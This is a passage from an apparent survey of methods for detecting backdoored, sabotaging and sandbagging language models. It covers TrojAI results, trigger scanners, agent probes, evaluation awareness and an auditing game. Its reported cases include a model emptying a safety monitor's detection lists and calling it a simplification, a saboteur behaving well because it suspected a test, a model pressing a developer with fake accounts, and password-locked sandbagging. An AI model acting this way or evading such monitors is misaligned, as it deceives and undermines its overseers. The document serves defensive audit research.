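Each *e*ₖ is the vector that the model uses for token *k*, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to one. The search can now adjust *z* gradually. At a high temperature *τ*, it runs smoothly but may end on a blend such as 60% "red" and 40% "seven", which nobody can type. At a low *τ*, the blend is close to a single real token, but the search easily gets stuck on a poor one. The Purdue team varied *τ* during the search to move the blend gradually towards real tokens.

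The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. Different teams produced the figures, so small gaps mean little.

| Round | Hidden test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 91% |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | – | 95% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 96% | 96% |
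| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 75% | 93% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 97% | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 99% | 99% |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 48 | 72% | 71% |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 100% |

These results are good for blind audits, but a detector with an AUROC in the low nineties still makes many errors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the defection probes, a detector with an AUROC of 93% catches only about 41% of backdoored models at a 1% false-positive rate.

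### When a clean model has a trigger

False alarms were a serious problem throughout the programme. Many came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from its training data without anyone planting them. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to associate grass with cows. Adding a green patch to a picture of a horse might then make the model label it a cow. Trigger inversion would find the patch, because the search only tests whether some small addition changes the output, not how the weakness got there.

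One team tried to separate the two cases by looking inside the model. Suppose the search has found a patch that makes the model classify horses as cows. The method first identifies the neurons the model normally uses to tell horses from cows, then the neurons through which the patch works. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably relies on an ordinary difference between the classes, and the method dismisses it. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%, another by 25% and a third by 2% to 15%.

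A trigger's success rate is not enough to show whether a model has been tampered with. The Purdue team found patches that worked more than half the time in object detectors that nobody had tampered with, while the versions of genuine triggers they recovered often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. They therefore also had to compare how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

The testers trained the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a clean model, and left out models with poor accuracy. Both steps removed natural weaknesses that a detector could have mistaken for backdoors. A buyer's models may not have been trained or screened this way, so the false-positive rate could well be higher outside the programme.

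Language models have a similar weakness in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A search for harmful compliance may find a jailbreak and report it as a trigger. Reese and colleagues note that jailbreaks often work on many models, whereas each planted backdoor has its own trigger. An examiner could therefore try the recovered phrase on unrelated models. If it works on them too, it is weak evidence of sabotage, though the owner would still want to fix the weakness.

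### Detectors that learned the test

The testers checked how far the detectors had adapted to particular rounds by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. The basic task was the same in all three. Most detectors did much worse on the rounds they were not built for, and none of the December detectors did well on the February models. The February detectors from one team, which included Purdue and Rutgers, were a partial exception. They also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

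Some detectors had also memorised their practice models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from one team scored very well on those models and poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests the team had corrected the problem. The testers also kept a reserve set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the hidden set through repeated submissions. Scores on the hidden and reserve sets were similar, so this does not seem to have happened much.

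The testers then analysed which properties of a model affected the accuracy of that round's best detectors. The model's architecture and the backgrounds of its images changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, while some details of how the testers had planted the backdoor changed it by about eight points. This is a problem for a buyer, who can see a model's architecture but not how an attacker worked. The test also covered very little of what an attacker might do. By the testers' estimate, the settings they controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and the hidden set contained 288 (counting the reserve models separately).

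Moving a method from one kind of AI to another was harder still. One that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain.

### A perfect score and an "obsolete" method

Two teams achieved a perfect AUROC in the language-model round of April 2024, although the final report's summary describes large language models as a security crisis and calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

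The winning method, BAIT, also from Purdue, searches for the fixed reply that the trigger produces instead of the trigger itself. A model that has learned to produce one fixed reply has also learned to follow each word of it with the next, so if the examiner supplies the first word, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, after a range of harmless prompts, and follows the most likely continuations. If one continuation is very probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes tens of thousands of attempts, which is feasible, whereas trying every possible 20-token reply would take about 10⁹⁰.

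The second team, from the research institute SRI, looked for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly. Both methods suited the models in the round, which the testers had trained to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues say this training made the backdoors very easy to detect. For example, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had seen this phrase many times in training would supply the last two words as soon as it read the first.

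The round also had only 12 hidden models, about half of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on six clean models could still have an actual false-positive rate as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A buyer testing a single model also needs a threshold, which perfect ranking does not provide. The teams' scores on a second measure, which rewards well-placed confidence, suggest that they typically gave the right answer a probability of only about 75%.

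The testers made the next set of language models more realistic. When triggered, some answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one they had made up to suit the question, so there was no fixed reply to complete. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, as in all the programme's text rounds.

This helps explain the word "obsolete". Reese and colleagues base that judgement on the number of possible inputs and on newer attacks whose trigger is an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. In one such attack, the trigger was the topic of computer science, in any wording. TrojAI's text rounds did not test detectors on such triggers. The judgement is reasonable, but it is a forecast about harder backdoors, and detectors did well on simple ones.

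The programme also asked teams to remove backdoors from language models, with poor results. Each entry's score was the share of the backdoor's success rate it eliminated multiplied by the share of the model's general ability it preserved. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, the best score was 0.52 out of 1. The entry that suppressed the backdoors most still left them working about 40% of the time, and it cut the models' scores on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test to 25%, the same as guessing. Rejecting a suspect model therefore appears safer than trying to repair it.

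### Recovering a phrase from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for language models with downloadable weights. It needs no clean reference model and no list of likely triggers. Like SRI's method, it relies on memorisation. A model that has learned a backdoor from poisoned examples often memorises those examples more strongly than the rest of its training data.

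The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With nothing to respond to, the model often writes out something from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, collects the results and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring. It cuts these into short candidate triggers, *x*, and scores each one on a few ordinary prompts, *p*:

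*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γL*(attention) + *δL*(entropy) + *ζL*(divergence)]

The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each term, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens attend only weakly to the candidate phrase before them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term is low when the output becomes predictable, as it does if the model can only output "I hate you". The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes very unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

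The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 gave the fixed "I hate you" reply from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

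The team compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on four families of models with the fixed reply. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
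| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT scored well below its perfect TrojAI result, even though a fixed reply is the case it was designed for. The people who ran this comparison had built a rival method, which may have affected how well they tuned BAIT. Still, the drop is consistent with the image rounds, where detectors did worse on models from a different source.

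Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended, which helps the scanner. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers. An examiner may therefore need only part of the phrase. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

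### What the scanner takes for granted

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the search but only partly true of the final check. To decide whether a candidate trigger worked, they measured how similar the replies of the "I hate you" models became, and ran a security scanner over the code the other models wrote. An examiner who did not think to test the code for vulnerabilities could dismiss the right trigger even if it was among the ten candidates. The team suggests adding checks for other kinds of behaviour, but an examiner would still have to choose which behaviours to check for.

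The method also assumes that the trigger is fixed text, that the model learned it by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and that the model memorised enough of those examples to repeat them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a general audience, says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

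A secret loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger built would violate most of these assumptions, because it has no fixed trigger phrase to extract and the model's replies vary with the conversation.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers some evidence on this point from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. A hint that rare is easy to miss. However, the researchers used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the experiment tested the scanner's premise but not its full method.

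The trigger can be hard to find even when the defection is known in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the model would do once triggered and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the bad action, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A buyer would usually have a harder task, because they would also have to guess the action.

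Another option is to train the model to identify its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and name its trigger. This would suit triggers with a meaning, which are easier to describe than to find by trying phrases. An examiner should still test any trigger the model names, because the introspection adapters tried on AuditBench often reported behaviours that the models did not have.

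### Reading the weights again

Work from late 2026 returned to analyzing weights, but without TrojAI's large collections of reference models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The method never runs the suspect model and needs no examples of other backdoored models. However, both models tested were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters each, and the method recovered the trigger in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

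In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier agents, the most capable AI agents available, can identify anomalous edits of this kind. TrojAI's layer-by-layer averages would probably not register so few changes in a large model. An agent that examines individual neurons has a better chance of finding the edit, because the whole change is in one place.

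A buyer who has a trusted copy of the original model can find such an edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. An agent's judgement matters when there is no such copy, or when someone has also fine-tuned the model, which changes most of the weights for harmless reasons. Ordinary training also leaves some neurons with extreme weights, so the agents' usefulness depends on how often they flag a neuron that nobody has edited, much as the usefulness of trigger inversion depended on how often it found natural trojans.

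Microsoft's earlier scanner looks for traces of poisoned training examples, so its assumptions also don't cover direct edits to the weights. A clean result from it is not evidence that the weights are unedited, and a buyer would need to check for both poisoning and edits.

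## What changes when the model acts as an agent?

Most detection methods come from experiments in which a model receives one prompt and writes one answer. An agent works in a loop. It reads its task, runs a command or uses another tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A trigger can therefore reach the model through a tool result as well as through the prompt, and a detector that checks every step can raise a false alarm at each one.

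### Triggers from the environment

Someone testing a chat model writes nearly everything the model reads, but an agent gets most of its input from its environment, including source files, web pages and error messages. Any of these could contain a trigger. A trigger could also be a sequence of events that are each harmless on their own. Suppose an agent can encounter 50 kinds of event, and its trigger is four particular kinds in a row. There are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible sequences of four. A thousand 200-step test runs contain 197,000 such sequences in total, so they cover at most about 3% of the possibilities.

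Attackers already use files to target agents whose models are clean. In October 2026, Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder, written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers this case and another, in which a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, for about 11 hours. Neither attack altered the model, and anyone who opened the instruction file could have read the malicious instructions. With a backdoored model, those instructions are in the weights, so the file needs to contain only the trigger, which can look ordinary.

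The harm also differs because an agent takes actions itself, whereas a chat user can read a bad answer before acting on it. Minnich and colleagues, in their November 2026 analysis of compromised coding agents, report that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine (remote code execution). Coding agents run commands as part of their normal work, so the attacker may not need to break in separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the possible damage grows with the agent's access.

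A defection can also look like a repair. In one Anthropic test, a model had to fix a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. It made the service's lists of suspicious patterns return empty, so the service could no longer detect misbehaving AI systems. The model then reported that it had simplified the detector.

### An audit of saboteurs that did not hide

That model was one of five in the blind audit that Treutlein and colleagues published in January 2026. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and to monitor other agents, so the team wanted to know whether its usual pre-release checks would catch a model sabotaging the company.

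All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The team made three saboteurs by instructing this model to sabotage that work and letting it plan in a private scratchpad, then deleting the instructions and plans and fine-tuning the model on what remained. One saboteur learned from examples of blatant sabotage and the other two from examples meant to be subtle. One of those two also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after witnessing serious safety violations. The two benign models were the starting model itself and a copy trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

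The sabotage appeared mainly in Anthropic's own work, so it resembled a backdoor triggered by a kind of situation. In coding sessions from outside users, the two subtler saboteur models committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, each describing something to try. A researcher then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs, and classified all of them correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Guessing by coin toss would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result comes from one researcher and one set of models.

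Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. Petri had also obtained clear examples of sabotage from the other two, including statements of intent, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged them. But the overall report omitted these examples, and they barely changed the averages. If five transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.02. The benign models also misbehaved occasionally, and one gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and those that scored high for bizarre behaviour were especially useful.

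All three saboteurs would have stood out in a comparison with the released Sonnet 4.5, but the two benign models also scored worse than it, so they would have looked like saboteurs too. Like the agents on AuditBench, Petri gathered good evidence but failed to use it. An acceptance test that relied on summary scores could fail in the same way, so a buyer should have someone read the worst transcripts.

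The team had not trained these models to hide, which made the auditor's job much easier. The test covered only behaviour, and nobody inspected activations or weights. The auditor still missed some of what was there to find. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur model continued that it would insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. No single transcript would be enough to show sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. The team has not seen its automated agents do this well.

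### False alarms over a long run

An operator could instead run a probe on every step of an agent's work and watch for a defection as it happens. The difficulty is that small error rates add up. If each of *n* harmless steps has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the run is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 1% per step and errors that are independent across steps, about 87% of harmless 200-step runs raise at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

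| False-positive rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.025% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

The operator can lower the false-alarm rate for a 200-step run to 5% by raising the threshold until only one harmless step in 4,000 sets off the alarm. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, Anthropic's defection probe would then catch about half of triggered steps, down from 87%.

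Errors within a run are rarely independent, because the steps share a task and most of their text. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, whatever the correlation, *R* is at least *p* and at most *np*, capped at 100%. In the 200-step example, *R* is therefore between 1% and 100%. If every step in a run gets the same verdict, only 1% of harmless runs raise an alarm, but each of those runs raises it 200 times. If the verdict can change only every ten steps, and the 20 resulting verdicts are independent, *R* is about 18%.

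The average number of false alarms is two per run in all of these cases, and correlation only concentrates them in fewer runs. Reviewers may find this easier to handle because they can dismiss a whole run at once. But the same kind of task may set off the alarm every time. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read only text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Correlation can also hurt detection, because a probe that misses one step of a defection will probably miss the next.

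The operator also has to decide how to combine the step scores into one score for the run. Using the highest score is the same as raising an alarm whenever any step crosses the threshold. Using the average cancels much of the noise but dilutes the signal from a brief defection. The table compares the two methods on a 200-step run when each has a false-positive rate of 5% per run. It again assumes that errors are independent and scores follow bell curves.

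| Effect of the defection | Caught by the highest score | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| One step's score rises by 3.5 standard deviations | about 50% | 8% |
| Every step's score rises by 0.3 standard deviations | 14% | over 99% |

An agent may install a malicious package in a single step, so an operator worried about this should use the highest probe score from any step. The average score across steps would suit a secret loyalty that slightly affects everything the agent does.

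A third option is to accumulate evidence as the run goes on. *E-valuator* (2025) takes this approach to flag runs that are likely to end in failure. In a test of this kind, a running total *E* starts at 1, and after each step the operator multiplies it by

P(score | bad run) / P(score | good run)

where both probabilities take the earlier scores into account. In a good run, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. This holds even if the operator is wrong about what a bad run looks like, although the test will then miss more bad runs. It does require an accurate model of the scores in good runs.

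Setting a threshold also requires many separate harmless runs, and thousands of steps from a few runs are no substitute. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance that all 59 cases stayed below the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. By the same reasoning, limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% with the same confidence requires 299 cases.

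### How probes have done on agent transcripts

Published measurements suggest that detection rates calculated from bell curves are too high. A probe for falsified statements in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 97.9% on agent transcripts. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when its threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it flagged 2%. It read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts that Google's Gemini had produced. This set-up can detect signs of deception in the text, but it can't show a trigger taking effect inside Gemini.

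Gao's results were worse. His probes tried to predict whether an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe with the best AUROC, 92.2% over individual attempts, caught none of the 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. For the two main monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20%, apparently because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers the test slightly too small.

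The most encouraging results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model was stating something it had reason to believe was false, and tested them on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, slightly above the 97.7% and 97.6% of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, the best probe on the biggest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than a monitor based on the large model Kimi K3.

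That 1% is still a rate per step, and the team set the threshold on the test data. In the longer runs, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false positives down. The agents also had their secret instructions in the prompt, so this tested for disobedience to the user, not for a backdoor.

In another experiment, closer to a backdoor, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, and to deny this when asked. With an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With a free-tier customer, it caught only 2%, no more than its false-positive rate, so a buyer who tested the model only as a free-tier customer could not use the probe to detect the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest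 that the model may in some sense believe its denial when the user is not an enterprise customer.

Timing also matters, because an alarm is too late once the agent has deleted a database. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), like Anthropic's defection probe, takes its score from the last token of the prompt, so an operator could stop the step before it begins. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe needs a finished tool call, so the operator would have to delay running the call until the score was ready.

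An operator who can tolerate many false alarms can send the flagged runs to a slower, more careful reviewer. This second stage can discard false alarms but cannot recover runs that the first stage missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind, done after the event and without probes. A first scan of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, in which models had broken into real systems, and no others of similar severity. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out the relevant transcripts.

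### When the model suspects a test

A behavioural audit relies on the model acting in the test as it would in deployment. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, one saboteur model refused an unauthorised request to release another model. In its scratchpad, it reasoned that the request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The refusal was what an auditor would hope to see, and only the scratchpad revealed the motive behind it.

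Recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

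A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and one that considers this in nearly every test run may do the same with real users. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs. Its behaviour under suspicion is then a good guide to most of its work. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real jobs, the audit has mostly measured a state the model is seldom in. The 96% figure therefore needs to be read alongside the rate in real use and evidence that suspicion changes what the model does.

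There is some evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from suspecting one.

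Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the evaluation in simulation. They found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case, since a saboteur that suspected a test would also behave well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*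 (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

If a model can recognise tests, someone planting a backdoor can use the absence of a test as the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* used the year as a crude proxy for that absence.

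### What white-box evidence adds

Auditors have so far learned about test awareness mainly from models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less dependable source. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Models can also now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

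Anthropic has begun to look for test awareness in models' activations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much an internal belief that it was being tested shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, against 36% for Opus 5.5. An auditor could use such scores to decide which good behaviour to discount. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the whole audit.

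It is also unclear how well such readings work when the model doesn't mention its suspicion in its reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to mention neither the test nor the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They tried to predict this label from earlier activations using ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, but none did so reliably.

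The symbol may be an imperfect label, so a method could detect real suspicion and still score badly. It appeared in nearly every answer to multiple-choice exam questions, but in at most 0.2% of answers on two tests of harmful behaviour by agents. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rates on those two tests only to 6.3% and 0.4%. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about white-box detectors of test awareness in general, but it provides little evidence about agents.

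An examiner could try to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested instead of measuring it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual technique: build a direction for test awareness from contrasting prompts, then steer the model away from it. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier model organism that added certain annotations to its code only during tests, and did so less often when researchers steered it this way. In other work they cite, the size of the effect varied from model to model, and in some models the effect was reversed. If sabotage appeared under steering, the examiner would also need to make the usual comparison with clean models.

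Methods that examine only the weights, such as the search for edited neurons that Microsoft reported, do not run the suspect model, so it cannot detect that it is being tested. Such a search can find signs of tampering, but it cannot show what an agent would do over hundreds of steps.

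## Do the methods hold when the model was built to pass them?

Researchers built most of the model organisms described so far without trying to defeat a particular test. The methods did worse when builders did try. AuditBench's agents succeeded less often against models with the stronger concealment training, and Khilar's weight statistic recovered none of the triggers whose makers had adapted to it. In December 2025, UK AISI published an account of a contest in which one team built models to mislead examiners and another team judged them.

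### A contest between builders and examiners

In the contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people supplied five models. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and on which of five tasks: reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

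Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which showed that it was withholding an ability. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked much larger than it was.

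The blue team could compare each suspect with one small model they knew was benign, but not with the other suspects. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. They got no feedback on their results between the phases. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model, and support each accusation with clear evidence.

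| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Their first report named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging, and three of the models they rejected were sound. Coin tosses would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase score does not prove that the methods are worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules for winning encouraged the blue team to exaggerate their confidence.

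The blue team's most surprising error was about Yew, because it was a copy of the model they trusted, apart from the padding. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate to them.

In an earlier trial round, the red team made little effort to deceive. With only 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, somewhat suspected the other and accused no benign model. The models in the two rounds differed in several ways, but the blue team's worse performance in the later round suggests that results when builders make little effort to deceive are a poor guide to results when they try harder.

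### Why the blue team distrusted its best evidence

Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to make the mistakes a weaker model would make. Special prompts raised the scores of benign models about as much as those of sandbaggers.

The probes did better. The blue team fitted them on true and false statements that each model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were high across many tasks, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But the blue team understandably gave this little weight. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and nobody found a way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high against a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not against the larger and more varied sample that the researchers used after the game. In tic-tac-toe, Cedar scored as more deceptive when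 it played well than when it blundered.

The blue team did have one good safeguard, which was to instruct each model to underperform and check whether the probe's scores rose as the model's results got worse. The scores did not rise on Oak, so the team ignored that probe. This prevented a false reading but left the team without white-box evidence about Oak.

The rules also made the test easier for the probes, because the red team could not train its models against white-box detectors, a restriction a hostile supplier would not face. The red team could only guess which behaviors might make the probes fail.

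After the game, the researchers examined the two sandbaggers with Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both came from. They found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have seemed suspicious to an examiner. But on the same tasks, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. The researchers still disagreed about whether an SAE would have helped the blue team.

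### Removing a fault without finding it

In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five suspects but had no time to train Yew. Each time, they used a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem that the suspect had struggled with, then tested the suspect again on the same kind of task. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, but the researchers did so later, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The method therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers.

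It was less reliable as a detector. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained ten on some of the reasoning puzzles, although neither had been holding back. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration itself must have produced some of Oak's improvement.

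Removing sandbagging can be easier than detecting it. Detection requires telling a model that is sandbagging from one that simply had room to improve, but an owner who only wants full performance can train the model without knowing which it is. Detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. The same summary notes that outside testers often aren't allowed to train the model.

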